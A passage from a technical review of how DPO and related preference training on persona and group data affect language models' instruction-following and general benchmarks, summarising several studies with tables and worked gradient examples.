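In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) directly measured instruction-following before and after DPO. Chatbots with a memory of the user put personal details into the prompt even when they are irrelevant to the question, so the researchers gave 15 models a test of emotional understanding, with questions such as how Kevin will probably feel about an unexpected promotion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 90.9% correctly without a user profile, 80.1% with the profile of a privileged user and 77.4% with that of a disadvantaged one. Llama 3.2, with 90 billion parameters, scored 84.9%, 64.9% and 62.2% in the same three conditions.

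The researchers then used DPO to train two small models to resist this influence. They took general questions from the Tülu 3 training data and added a randomly chosen user profile to each. A language model wrote several answers, some after being told to check whether the profile mattered. The chosen answer had to be correct, unaffected by the profile and explicit that the profile was irrelevant. The rejected answer was incorrect, and in about half the pairs it was also influenced by the profile. A reward model filtered out pairs without a clear difference in quality. The paper's appendix describes a somewhat different selection process, but the rejected answer was always wrong in that version too.

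Fang and colleagues trained on about 500 pairs for three passes, updating all the weights. The learning rate was 0.000005, ten times what Mondal and colleagues used. In the table, the profile gap is accuracy with privileged profiles minus accuracy with disadvantaged ones.

| Test | Gemma 2 (2B), before and after | Qwen 3 (1.7B), before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 55.7% → 62.4% | 59.6% → 66.4% |
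| Instruction-following | 59.5% → 55.4% | 60.9% → 58.8% |
| Emotional understanding, with profiles | 53.3% → 63.7% | 59.1% → 60.3% |
| Profile gap, in points | 5.5 → −2.3 | 1.7 → 0.4 |

MMLU rose by almost 7 points in both models, perhaps because every pair also contrasted a right answer with a wrong one. Instruction-following fell by 4.1 points in Gemma and 2.1 in Qwen. The paper doesn't name the instruction-following test or give its size. If the test had 541 prompts, as IFEval does, each score would have a standard error of about 2.1 points, so Qwen's drop could easily be due to chance and Gemma's would be borderline. The researchers also removed repetitive and empty answers, which would hide some of the failures that overly strong training can cause.

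Fang and colleagues rewarded answers that stayed the same whoever was asking, whereas a group-conditioned model should change its answer when the prompt describes a novice. The experiment therefore shows that 500 narrow preference pairs may be enough to reduce instruction-following while knowledge scores rise, but not that learning a group's preferences has the same effect.

### A partial repeat in three models

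Several of the same researchers ran a similar experiment the following year in *DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), using questions with no single right answer, such as how to handle a dispute at work. They labelled each step of a model's written reasoning with the value it appealed to, and measured how much the sequence of values changed, which they call drift, when the prompt mentioned an irrelevant fact about the user. For instance, a user who mentioned being conventionally attractive might get an answer that reasoned about emotional connection instead of fairness.

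To build the preference pairs, a judge model rated ten answers to each question. The chosen answer had the top score for helpfulness, was not distracted by the personal detail and explained that the detail was irrelevant. The rejected answer was less helpful and either was distracted or lacked that explanation. A Claude model then rewrote both answers in the same format, which makes these pairs more contrastive than the earlier ones.

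Fang and colleagues trained each model once on these persona pairs alone and once on an equal mix of persona pairs and general-purpose pairs from Tülu. Each cell below gives the scores before training, after training on the persona pairs alone, and after training on the mix.

| Test | Qwen 3 (4B) | Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | Gemma 2 (2B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval prompts with every instruction followed | 52.9 / 48.4 / 46.8 | 28.7 / 34.0 / 33.6 | 19.0 / 16.6 / 17.8 |
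| IFEval instructions followed | 69.7 / 68.0 / 69.0 | 70.9 / 65.5 / 66.5 | 64.1 / 61.2 / 62.0 |
| MMLU-Redux | 94.2 / 94.2 / 95.2 | 90.9 / 90.9 / 91.3 | 55.3 / 55.3 / 57.1 |
| GSM8K | 93.9 / 93.7 / 95.0 | 83.4 / 87.1 / 87.3 | 44.9 / 53.3 / 53.6 |

After training on the persona pairs alone, all three models followed a smaller share of individual instructions, with drops of 1.6 to 5.4 points. On the stricter measure, Qwen and Gemma got worse but Phi-4-mini improved by 5.4 points. The earlier loss of instruction-following therefore appears again, though not on every measure, but the earlier rise in MMLU does not.

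Both findings are uncertain because a model judge produced all these scores, including those for IFEval, which a program can check exactly. Fang and colleagues left out cases where the judge was unsure and acknowledge that the scores varied between runs, especially on MMLU. Yet the MMLU scores before and after training on the persona pairs differ by at most 0.01 points in all three models. Noisy scoring is unlikely to produce such close agreement, so those entries may be mistaken.

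Raising the share of general-purpose pairs, apparently from 50% to 90%, seemed to repair the damage. The proportion of instructions followed rose by 7.5 points in Gemma, 3.2 in Qwen and 1.8 in Phi-4-mini. If these gains are relative to the 50% mixture, Gemma and Qwen ended above their starting scores and Phi-4-mini remained below its own. The larger share also made Qwen and Phi-4-mini slightly less resistant to personal details.

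The study also included online training with group relative policy optimisation. With one version, which rewarded stable reasoning and correct formatting, the proportion of instructions followed stayed level in Phi-4-mini and Gemma and rose by 3.5 points in Qwen. Because of the formatting reward, this is not a clean comparison with DPO.

### Roles assigned in the prompt

Changing the prompt alone can reduce instruction-following more than any of these DPO runs did. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) started from real conversations where users had given a chatbot a role, such as a doctor or an experienced engineer. They wrote two versions of each request, differing only in the role, and added the same one to three IFEval-style constraints to both. In one example, the prompt asked for a guideline on treating heart failure with no commas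 and a title in a set format. The ordinary answer met both constraints, but the answer given in the role of a cardiologist did not.

The researchers tested eight models on about 1,340 of these matched requests. Each request began a conversation of up to five turns with a simulated user. A program checked the constraints, and a model judge rated the content from 1 to 5. "Expert depth" in the table means reasoning that goes beyond a generic explanation, and "procedure" means how complete and usable the result is.

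| Model | All constraints met, without role → with role | Change in expert depth | Change in procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 76.9% → 52.4% | +0.99 | +0.69 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 80.3% → 53.4% | +0.92 | +0.63 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 80.3% → 53.2% | +0.98 | +0.63 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 84.5% → 55.6% | +0.96 | +0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% → 58.3% | +0.39 | +0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9% → 58.0% | −0.01 | −0.24 |
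| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4% → 60.1% | +0.53 | +0.19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0% → 58.9% | +0.05 | +0.19 |

Every model met fewer constraints with a role, a drop of 17 to 30 points, but most gave deeper and more usable answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved on neither measure, and Llama's gain in depth was too small to distinguish from chance.

Adding a role sometimes improved answers substantially. When asked how to predict sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries, a model given no role produced a generic data-science pipeline. With "as a data scientist" in the prompt, the answer used a method suited to rare cases and included a warning that the fluids normally given for sepsis can be dangerous after a brain injury. But part of the average gain came from longer answers. When Ji and colleagues adjusted for length in the Qwen models, the improvement in depth shrank from 0.97 to 0.36 and the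 improvement in procedure from 0.69 to 0.21. The same adjustment barely changed the loss in instruction-following.

Compliance fell most for constraints on the body of the answer, such as required or forbidden words and length limits, and for fixed closing phrases. It fell less for requirements about titles and section labels.

The eight models in the table score between 75% and 89% without a role, but with a role they all fall between 52% and 60%, from a 4-billion-parameter model to GPT-5.4. If roles simply distracted the models, the strongest would probably cope much better than the weakest. Some of the prompts with roles may have made their constraints hard for any model to satisfy, in which case the drop partly reflects how the test was built. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, since Luz de Araujo and colleagues had also found that models followed exact instructions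 less accurately when playing a role.

### Personality traits without a prompt

IFEval scores moved in the opposite direction in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, where Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed models' personalities without prompts or training. Their method finds neurons that are more active in text showing a high or low level of a trait, such as extraversion, then amplifies or suppresses those neurons as the model writes. They applied ten settings, high and low for each of the "Big Five" personality traits, to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

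All ten settings raised the average IFEval score, by 10.9 to 15.1 points, but lowered the score on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, in every model. Low extraversion reduced the BBH score most, by an average of 39.5 points from a starting score of about 62%. The settings often reduced accuracy on mathematics as well.

The gain on IFEval may reflect low starting scores more than any effect of personality. Before any steering, the four models scored between 34% and 48%, whereas Pyatkin and colleagues reported scores above 80% for some models with only 2 billion parameters. Something in the test set-up, such as the prompt format or a limit on answer length, may have lowered the unmodified models' scores, and steering could then have raised them just by changing the form of the answers. Chen and colleagues used the same set-up with and without steering, so the improvement is real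 within their test, but it is weak evidence that giving a model a personality makes it better at following instructions.

### DPO beside prompting and supervised fine-tuning

Unlike the experiments above, *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO with prompting and SFT on the same task, for emotions and personality traits. It also tested vector injection, which adds a fixed direction to the model's internal activations as it writes. The table shows representative results for emotions in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o judged whether open-ended answers expressed the intended emotion and rated the quality of the text from 1 to 5.

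| Method | Answers expressing the emotion | Multiple-choice self-reports | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | – | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Prompt, instructions only | 74.6% | 100% | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| Prompt with examples, strong wording | 87.3% | 100% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Vector injection in two layers | 74.5% | 98.6% | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| SFT | 73.5% | 46.7% | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| DPO | 57.8% | 34.0% | 4.5 | 3.8 |

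DPO had the weakest effect in this table and lowered coherence by 0.9 points, compared with 0.4 for SFT and 0.1 for the simple prompt. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also report that DPO training was unstable. Longer DPO training changed the expressed emotion unpredictably and consistently made the text worse, whereas longer SFT training strengthened the effect fairly smoothly and maintained the quality of the text.

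This contradicts the August study of American groups, where DPO had the stronger effect and disturbed style less when both methods used the same pairs. Banayeeanzade and colleagues instead selected a representative run for each method, and the two runs used different data. The SFT model in the table learned from sentences they had generated for the purpose, while the DPO model learned from social media posts labelled by emotion, such as "i gave up my internship with the dmrg and am feeling distraught". A model trained to write like this will lose points for coherence with either method, so the comparison can't separate the harm done by DPO from that done by its data.

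Models trained with either SFT or DPO to express personality traits did well on a multiple-choice questionnaire but worse when they had to respond to situations or write freely. Group-conditioned models tested only on survey questions could have the same weakness.

The researchers also looked for side effects on safety, truthfulness and fairness. Steering a model toward joy, whether by vector injection or by prompting, made it easier to persuade to do harmful tasks. SFT toward neuroticism had the same effect, while prompting for openness made the model more careful about privacy. The side effects they highlight all come from methods other than DPO, so the study's evidence against DPO is mainly about how well the model writes.

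## Combining real and synthetic preference pairs

Real preference data is scarce for most groups, but a language model can generate synthetic data for any group a prompt can describe. In a pair, the prompt, the two responses and the choice between them can each come from people or from a model, so many pairs are part real and part synthetic. PLURAL's pairs, for example, combine real survey answers with synthetic text, while Ali and colleagues collected real ratings of synthetic responses.

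Developers can also combine real and synthetic data in four ways. They can pair a response from a real conversation with a generated one, as Microsoft did; mix pairs from people with pairs from models in one dataset; train on synthetic pairs first and real ones later; or add general-purpose pairs to a group's own. Most of the evidence on these combinations comes from training for general helpfulness, summarisation or safety, so applying it to groups is an extrapolation. The exceptions are Microsoft's experiment and *FSPO*, which trained a model to suit individual users.

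### A real and a synthetic response in one pair

When the two responses in a pair have different origins, the model can learn to recognise the origin instead of the preference. Suppose that the synthetic response is the chosen one in a share $q$ of the pairs. A model that has learned only to tell synthetic responses from real ones can bring the average DPO loss down to

$$L=-q\log q-(1-q)\log(1-q)$$

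If $q$ is 0.5, the loss stays at 0.693, its value before training, so recognising a response's origin doesn't help. If users complain nine times as often as they give praise, Microsoft's design makes $q$ equal to 0.9, and the loss falls to 0.325 before the model has learned anything about novices or experts. If the synthetic response is always preferred, the loss can fall to zero.

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested pairs of this kind in safety training. They gave six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters the same SFT, then ran DPO on 10,000 prompts with responses from different sources. In some versions, the chosen response always came from GPT-4o, a larger open model or an existing dataset, and the rejected one from the model being trained. In others, a reward model picked the best and worst responses from a pool, or from several answers by the model being trained.

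Each model then received 100 harmful requests. The table averages the results over the six models. The first measure is the share of answers that GPT-4o gave the worst possible score for harm, and the second is a cruder count of answers without a standard refusal phrase.

| Source of the responses | Most harmful score | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Existing dataset's response chosen, own rejected | 57% | 86% |
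| Larger model's response chosen, own rejected | 55% | 85% |
| GPT-4o's response chosen, own rejected | 54% | 77% |
| Pool of six models of similar size, picked by reward model | 28% | 63% |
| Original dataset's pairs, labelled by people | 26% | 74% |
| Pool of all 11 models, picked by reward model | 22% | 36% |
| Own responses only, picked by reward model | 14% | 54% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models learn safety best from their own responses. GPT-4o's scores support this for all six models, but when safety was measured by refusal phrases, responses pooled from 11 models worked as well or better. On both measures, the worst method was to treat another source's response as automatically better. Using responses from several models did much less harm when a reward model scored each one, because a response's source then no longer determined whether it was chosen.

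Two further observations support the shortcut explanation. When the chosen responses came from GPT-4o, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple linear classifier could separate chosen from rejected responses nearly perfectly. When they came from the model itself, the loss fell slowly and the classifier's scores for chosen and rejected responses overlapped. Safety was best when the pairs were moderately separable, presumably because two nearly indistinguishable responses contain little preference to learn.

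The researchers didn't identify which features revealed the responses' origin. Using the pairs whose chosen responses came from an existing dataset, they tested three changes in separate runs. The share of harmful answers was 51% without any change, 49% after matching average lengths, 60% after removing stray formatting, and 53% after keeping only pairs whose responses were equally relevant. Matching length and format may therefore not be enough to hide the origin of responses in a group's pairs either.

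On general tests, the choice of source seemed to matter little. After similar training on general-purpose prompts, all seven methods averaged between 56.0% and 56.7% over five benchmarks, including MMLU and TruthfulQA. These models were separate from those in the safety tests. Some individual scores differed much more than the averages. Mistral 7B v0.3 scored 37% on MMLU and 50% on TruthfulQA when trained on GPT-4o's responses, compared with 43% and 39% when trained on its own. The study included no instruction-following benchmark.

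The paper also did not directly test whether a model learns to tell human text from machine text. Models wrote most of the responses in the existing dataset, though the paper calls them "human-chosen". The same is true of the real responses in chat logs. The origin of each response would probably be even more obvious in a pair that compares a person's own writing with a chatbot's.

The safest way to build a group's preference pairs is to have one model write both responses, as in the August study and PLURAL. If one response has to be real, a developer could balance the data so that real and synthetic responses are each preferred half the time, or have a model rewrite both responses in the same format, as in *DRIFTLENS*. Nobody has compared these remedies on a group's preference pairs.

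### Human and synthetic pairs in one dataset

If each pair comes entirely from one source, its origin doesn't indicate which response was chosen. But the sources can still give conflicting evidence about what people want, and the cheaper one will usually supply most of the pairs. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while a strong model's judgment costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data is noisier but less biased than synthetic data, which matters because a larger dataset averages out noise but not bias.

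In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and synthetic preference pairs at equal cost. They trained Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B for helpful conversation and for summarising Reddit posts, using SFT on the chosen responses and then DPO with LoRA. The human pairs came from existing datasets, mainly HelpSteer3 for helpfulness and TL;DR for summaries. For the synthetic pairs, an 8-billion-parameter model played a random persona to write the conversation or post, then wrote two responses. A 32-billion-parameter judge model compared the responses 32 times, and the one it preferred in the majority of comparisons became the chosen response.

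The researchers estimated that a human pair costs $1.30, compared with 1.0 cents for a synthetic pair in the helpfulness task and 1.9 cents in the summarisation task. The last column of the table shows how often a judge preferred Qwen's summary to a reference summary after Qwen was trained on human pairs. Without that training, the judge preferred Qwen's summary 41% of the time.

| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic pairs, helpfulness | Synthetic pairs, summaries | Qwen's summaries, human data |
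|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 | 33% |
| $200 | 153 | 19,600 | 10,300 | 23% |
| $300 | 230 | 29,400 | 15,500 | 20% |
| $400 | 307 | 39,200 | 20,600 | 21% |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 | 28% |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | – | – | 52% |

Synthetic data was at least as good as human data at every budget where both were tried. Most of the improvement came from the first few hundred dollars of synthetic data, and spending more either added little or made results worse. At the $1,000 budget, Olmo's win rate for helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4%, and the share of its answers that ended mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%.

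Human data overtook synthetic data only on helpfulness, and only for Llama and Qwen. Both did better with $13,000 of human data from HelpSteer3 than with any amount of synthetic data. The researchers tested no budget between $1,000 and $13,000, so the crossover could be anywhere in that range. On summaries, human data never caught up with synthetic data. Llama reached 59% with $13,000 of human data and 72% with the best synthetic budget, and Qwen did worse with $15,600 of human data than with synthetic data.

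For helpfulness, the advantage of synthetic data was mostly its lower price. Roughly 10,000 pairs cost about $100 as synthetic data and $13,000 as human data, and at that size the human pairs did better for two of the three models. The test also favoured the synthetic pairs, because its prompts came from Anthropic's HH dataset, which was the template for the synthetic conversations. The examples in HelpSteer3 are more than five times as long as those in HH.

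Training on real preference data can also make a model worse. Banerjee and colleagues trained on SHP, a dataset that infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments, and all three models ended up worse than before. Funny or highly visible comments also attract votes, and forum comments don't read like a chatbot's answers. Filtering by topic and by size of the vote gap didn't solve the problem. Developers who infer a group's preferences from its online behaviour run the same risk.

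The researchers also trained on mixtures of the two sources. With a total of $13,000, they spent between 95% and 99% on human pairs and the rest on synthetic ones. If $\alpha$ is the share spent on human data and $c$ is the cost of a pair, the ratio of human to synthetic pairs is

$$\frac{n_{\text{human}}}{n_{\text{synthetic}}}=\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{c_{\text{synthetic}}}{c_{\text{human}}}$$

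For helpfulness, spending 95% of the budget on human pairs and 5% on synthetic ones buys about 6.7 synthetic pairs for every human pair, and a 99:1 split still buys 1.3. Averaged over two runs, almost none of the mixtures beat the better of the two sources used alone. Llama's summaries won between 52% and 56% of comparisons after mixed training, compared with 59% after training on human data alone, even though the mixtures contained nearly all of the human pairs.

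Banerjee and colleagues suggest that mixing dilutes the better source, but dilution alone would give a result between the two. Length may be part of the explanation. Summaries averaged 213 tokens after training on human data, 92 after synthetic data and only 37 after mixed data, so the models learned something from the mixture that they did not learn from either source alone. The comparison was also slightly unfair to the mixtures, because it used the best synthetic result from any budget.

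Synthetic pairs, the cheaper source, could also distort the group's preference. Suppose that 70% of a group prefers response A, but a model simulating its members chooses A 90% of the time. With 6.7 synthetic pairs for every real one, A is the preferred response in 87% of the training pairs. Spending 99% of the budget on real pairs only lowers this to 81%. A developer who wants real choices to count for more has to discard synthetic pairs or give them less weight.

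Another option is to have people label the hard cases and a model label the rest. Lambert describes research in which this combination did best on a broad set of tests. For one group's preferences, the hard cases might be those where the model is unsure what the group would choose, though a model can also be confident and wrong.

None of these studies varied the ratio of real to synthetic pairs for a group and then measured general benchmarks. Mondal and colleagues came closest by training KTO with and without synthetic responses, but compared those versions only on how well they suited the group. Even for general training, Lambert wrote in September 2026 that no study had focused on the balance between human and AI feedback across a broad range of tasks. Banerjee and colleagues tested their models only on the two tasks they had trained them for, so their work doesn't fill that gap.

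### Synthetic users first, real people later

A developer could also train the model first on synthetic users, to teach it how tastes vary, and then on real choices, to correct it. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) tested the first stage by training the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 entirely on synthetic users and then trying it on real people.

In FSPO (few-shot preference optimisation), the prompt contains up to eight pairs that the user has already judged, followed by a new question. The model trains on many users with either the DPO or the IPO loss, so it learns to infer a person's taste from a few choices. For the main experiment, the researchers invented 1,500 people who varied in age, gender and location, and generated about 362,000 examples for training and development. The questions covered everyday topics, such as how to cook a good meal.

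Synthetic responses to the same question tend to be nearly identical. Singh and colleagues generated ten answers from the same model with the randomness turned up, and still measured an average similarity of 0.94, on a scale where 1 is identical in meaning. They therefore had the model first list different viewpoints, such as following a video or taking a cooking class, then write an answer from each. This reduced the similarity to 0.78, and using several models reduced it to 0.71. Using several models doesn't create the shortcut that Wang and colleagues found, as long as different users prefer different models' answers.

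The invented users' preferences also had to be consistent. A short description might not mention food, so the labelling model could prefer vegan recipes for that person in one pair and a steakhouse in the next. When a description didn't settle a choice, GPT-4o picked a response at random and added a detail to the description to justify the same choice in future. The researchers then relabelled all of that user's pairs with the finished description. This reduced the average uncertainty of a label from 0.64 nats, equivalent to a 66:34 split between the two responses, to 0.13 nats, equivalent to about 97:3. The researchers also showed each pair to the judge in both orders and discarded any where the verdict changed.

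The table shows how often GPT-4o, playing synthetic users who had not appeared in training, preferred each method's answer to the original model's.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Eight of the user's choices in the prompt, no training | 63.2% |
| SFT with the user's choices in the prompt | 62.8% |
| IPO without personalisation | 72.4% |
| FSPO with DPO | 81.3% |
| FSPO with IPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO with IPO, writing a description of the user first | 90.3% |
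| Full description of the user in the prompt, no training | 90.9% |

A model trained without any personalisation already won 72.4% of comparisons, so about two thirds of FSPO's advantage over the original model may come from better answers in general. The last row shows that prompting alone did just as well as FSPO when the prompt included a full description of the user, so FSPO mainly helps by inferring who the user is.

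In the human study, 50 people recruited online judged some pairs and then compared answers to 11 new questions. They preferred FSPO's answer to the original model's 68.2% of the time and to an SFT model's 72.3%. The answers were kept similar in length and format, so style is less likely to explain the preference. What the model learned from synthetic users therefore carried over to real people. But the participants never compared FSPO's answers with the unpersonalised IPO model's, or with answers meant for someone else, so the study doesn't show how much of their preference was due to personalisation.

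Singh and colleagues also applied FSPO to the real choices in PRISM. It predicted new choices correctly 82.8% of the time, compared with 61.7% for IPO without personalisation. They suggest fine-tuning a synthetically trained model on real preferences as those arrive, but did not test this. They report no general benchmark, so FSPO's effect on instruction-following is unknown.

### General-purpose pairs beside specific ones

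Adding general-purpose pairs trains the model on ordinary requests, but makes the group's preference a smaller part of what it learns. In *DRIFTLENS*, a larger share of such pairs seemed to repair a loss of instruction-following. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier example that combined general pairs with both global and local preferences. Native speakers of eight languages wrote harmful requests and marked each as globally or locally harmful. Asking how many laundry capsules would be fatal is harmful anywhere, but it takes local knowledge to appreciate the harm in asking why the Badjao, an indigenous group in the Philippines, shouldn't receive an education.

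The researchers took 50 global and 50 local requests from each language and had a model write variations on them. Two models answered, and GPT-4 chose the better answer. The requests therefore drew on local knowledge, but no native speaker chose between the answers.

Aakanksha and colleagues built the general-purpose pairs by machine-translating 10,000 examples from UltraFeedback, an English dataset, into the six languages used in training. Because machine translation leaves traces in the text, they kept only the preferred response from each translated example and paired it with a new response written directly in the same language. GPT-4 then chose the better of the two, picking the new response around 70% of the time in most languages. Whether a response had been translated was a useful signal here, because the researchers wanted the model to avoid sounding like a translation.

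The main mixture contained 5,457 safety pairs (about 15%) and 30,000 general ones. Training an 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 model on it, with SFT followed by DPO, made harmful answers 54.7% less common, and a judge preferred the trained model's answers to general questions over the original model's 71% of the time. This shows that a model can be trained for safety and still improve on general questions. However, the general pairs could have produced all of that improvement, and the safety pairs may have reduced it. Testing this would require a comparison with a model trained on the general pairs alone.

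Training on either global or local preferences also helped with the other. Training on local harms alone reduced global harms by 77.8%, more than training on global harms did. Training on global harms also reduced local harms, but by less. The two kinds of preference rarely conflict, since a model can refuse both kinds of harmful request. Groups that want opposite answers to the same question would gain less from shared training.

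General-purpose pairs also vary in how much they help instruction-following. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) took two models that had been through the same SFT and trained them on each of five public preference datasets with the same settings. They then selected pairs from all five datasets to build their own mixture, UltraMix. The table shows the models' IFEval scores.

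| Training data for DPO | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 72.5 | 68.1 |
| TuluDPO | 80.4 | 78.0 |
| ORPO | 71.7 | 73.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.6 | 75.7 |
| HelpSteer | 73.9 | 70.2 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 69.9 | 71.1 |
| UltraMix, first version (170,000 pairs) | 79.4 | 77.3 |
| UltraMix, second version (187,000 pairs) | 80.2 | 78.7 |
| UltraMix, final version (190,000 pairs) | 81.1 | 79.9 |

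TuluDPO raised Llama's score by 8 points, while UltraFeedback lowered it slightly. A developer who adds general pairs to protect instruction-following could therefore get very different results depending on the dataset.

To build UltraMix, Djuhera and colleagues used one model to rate the quality of each prompt and another to score its two responses. In four of the five datasets, the scoring model agreed with the recorded choice for only 70% to 80% of the pairs. The first version of UltraMix kept well-written prompts with high-scoring chosen responses and dropped the pairs where the scoring model disagreed. It matched or beat TuluDPO on average over 14 benchmarks but scored about a point lower on IFEval. The researchers then added 17,000 pairs, mainly mathematics and code, followed by 3,000 that asked for information or reasoning, and the IFEval score recovered.

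The paper credits the last 3,000 pairs with restoring instruction-following. These pairs raised IFEval by only about one point in each model, which is within the sampling error for 541 prompts, and they were not compared with 3,000 random pairs. The published composition is also inconsistent. The share of information-seeking pairs reportedly rose from 33.4% to 38.7% in that step, but 3,000 extra pairs could raise it to 34.5% at most.

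The same filter could do more damage to a group's pairs. A general reward model scores responses by broadly shared taste, so dropping every pair where it disagrees with the recorded choice would remove the choices that make the group distinctive. Keeping only those choices would also do harm, as Oh and colleagues found with their reward models. A developer could apply the filter only to the general-purpose pairs.

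Training Llama on Code-Preference-Pairs alone raised its score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 57.9% to 70.7%, but lowered its score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 55.0% to 45.1%. Training on the final UltraMix, which includes some of the same code pairs, raised HumanEval nearly as much, to 69.1%, and also raised ARC, to 58.7%. Most of the programming gain didn't depend on the specialised pairs, since TuluDPO alone reached 67.2% on HumanEval. A group's preferences may be harder to preserve in a mixture, because general-purpose data contains plenty of code but little evidence of what one particular group prefers.

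## Why general ability is lost or kept

A loss of general ability after training on a group's preference pairs has four main explanations. DPO can move probability to responses that nobody chose. The group's taste can conflict with what users ask for. The training data can be too narrow to maintain other abilities, and a model judge can score a change of style as a change of quality. Most of the evidence comes from general or safety training, so applying it to group preferences is often an inference.

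### Probability that goes to neither response

As the earlier numerical example showed, the DPO loss can fall while the chosen response becomes less probable. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this "likelihood displacement". The lost probability may go to paraphrases of the chosen response, which does no harm, but it can also go to responses that mean the opposite.

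In experiments that used a single prompt with one-word answers, preference training made the preferred answer less likely. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3% at its lowest point, mostly in favour of other spellings such as "yes". When OLMo 1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and the opposite answer, "Yes", became much more likely.

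The gradient shows how this can happen. A model gives each possible next word $z$ a score $W_z\cdot h$, where $h$ is the model's internal state and $W_z$ is a vector for that word. Higher scores mean higher probabilities. For a pair of one-word responses, a DPO step moves the internal state by

$$\Delta h\;\propto\;\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})\,(W_w-W_l)$$

so the score of any word $z$ changes in proportion to $W_z\cdot(W_w-W_l)$. Suppose the vectors are (−1, 0.2) for "No", (−1.5, 0) for "Never" and (1, 0) for "Yes". The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0.5, 0.2). A step in that direction changes the score of "Never" by −0.75, "No" by −0.46 and "Yes" by +0.5. "No" has gained on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" has gained far more. (Training also changes the vectors, which this example ignores.)

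For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's internal states over the chosen and rejected responses, the score is

$$\text{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

Researchers trained three models on sets of 512 preference pairs with different scores. The chosen responses lost more probability as the score rose, but gained probability in low-scoring sets. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the loss of probability. Similar wording therefore does not necessarily make contrastive pairs risky, and a developer can calculate the score before training.

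The score is also usually higher when the rejected response is longer, because internal states tend to point in similar directions. If every state were the same unit vector, a 50-token chosen response and a 200-token rejected one would score 50 × 200 − 50², or 7,500. With the lengths swapped, the score would be −30,000. A group that prefers short answers would supply many high-scoring pairs, although Razin and colleagues did not study groups.

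In their safety experiment, displacement made models refuse unsafe prompts less often. The researchers generated two responses to each unsafe prompt and trained the models to prefer refusals, but in over 70% of the pairs, both responses were already refusals. Training reduced the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B.

### Rejected responses that were already unlikely

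Pushing down an improbable response can have an even wider effect. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, separate the DPO gradient into an upward push on the chosen response and a downward push on the rejected one. If $\pi$ is the vector of probabilities for the next token and $e_l$ is a vector with 1 for the rejected token and 0 elsewhere, the downward push changes the scores by

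$$\Delta z=-\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})\,(e_l-\pi)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The rejected token's score falls and every other score rises, but each rises in proportion to its current probability. The table shows what one large push does to four possible outputs, with everything multiplying the bracket set to 1.

| Output | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
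|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 95.7% | 88.6% |
| B | 6% | 2.8% | 6.9% |
| C | 3% | 1.3% | 3.4% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Pushing down D, which was already unlikely, takes more probability from B and C than from D itself, and all of it goes to A. Ren and Sutherland call this the "squeezing effect". Pushing down A instead spreads its probability over the alternatives. In real DPO, the upward push on the chosen response partly offsets the squeezing effect. The $\pi$ terms cancel completely while the two responses share the same preceding text, but not after they diverge.

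Ren and Sutherland found that none of the responses they tracked became more probable during DPO. They suggest that the probability moves to whatever the model was already most confident about, which could make it repeat phrases. Balepur and colleagues' dialogue models repeated themselves, but the cause is unknown. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes the same concentration of probability and adds that it disproportionately affects low-probability responses.

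The squeezing effect is most likely when the responses come from another model or from people, because the model in training would rarely have written them. At least one response in each of Microsoft's pairs came from a different chatbot, yet the models trained on those pairs showed no clear loss on MT-Bench or Arena-Hard. In safety training, *More is Less* found the least harm when both responses came from the model itself. That result is consistent with both Ren and Sutherland's explanation and the shortcut explanation given earlier.

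*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) defines preference accuracy using only the change in the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, so testing a model on new preference pairs would not reveal either problem. Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often harmless, because DPO has improved general instruction-following in many cases.

### When the group's taste conflicts with the request

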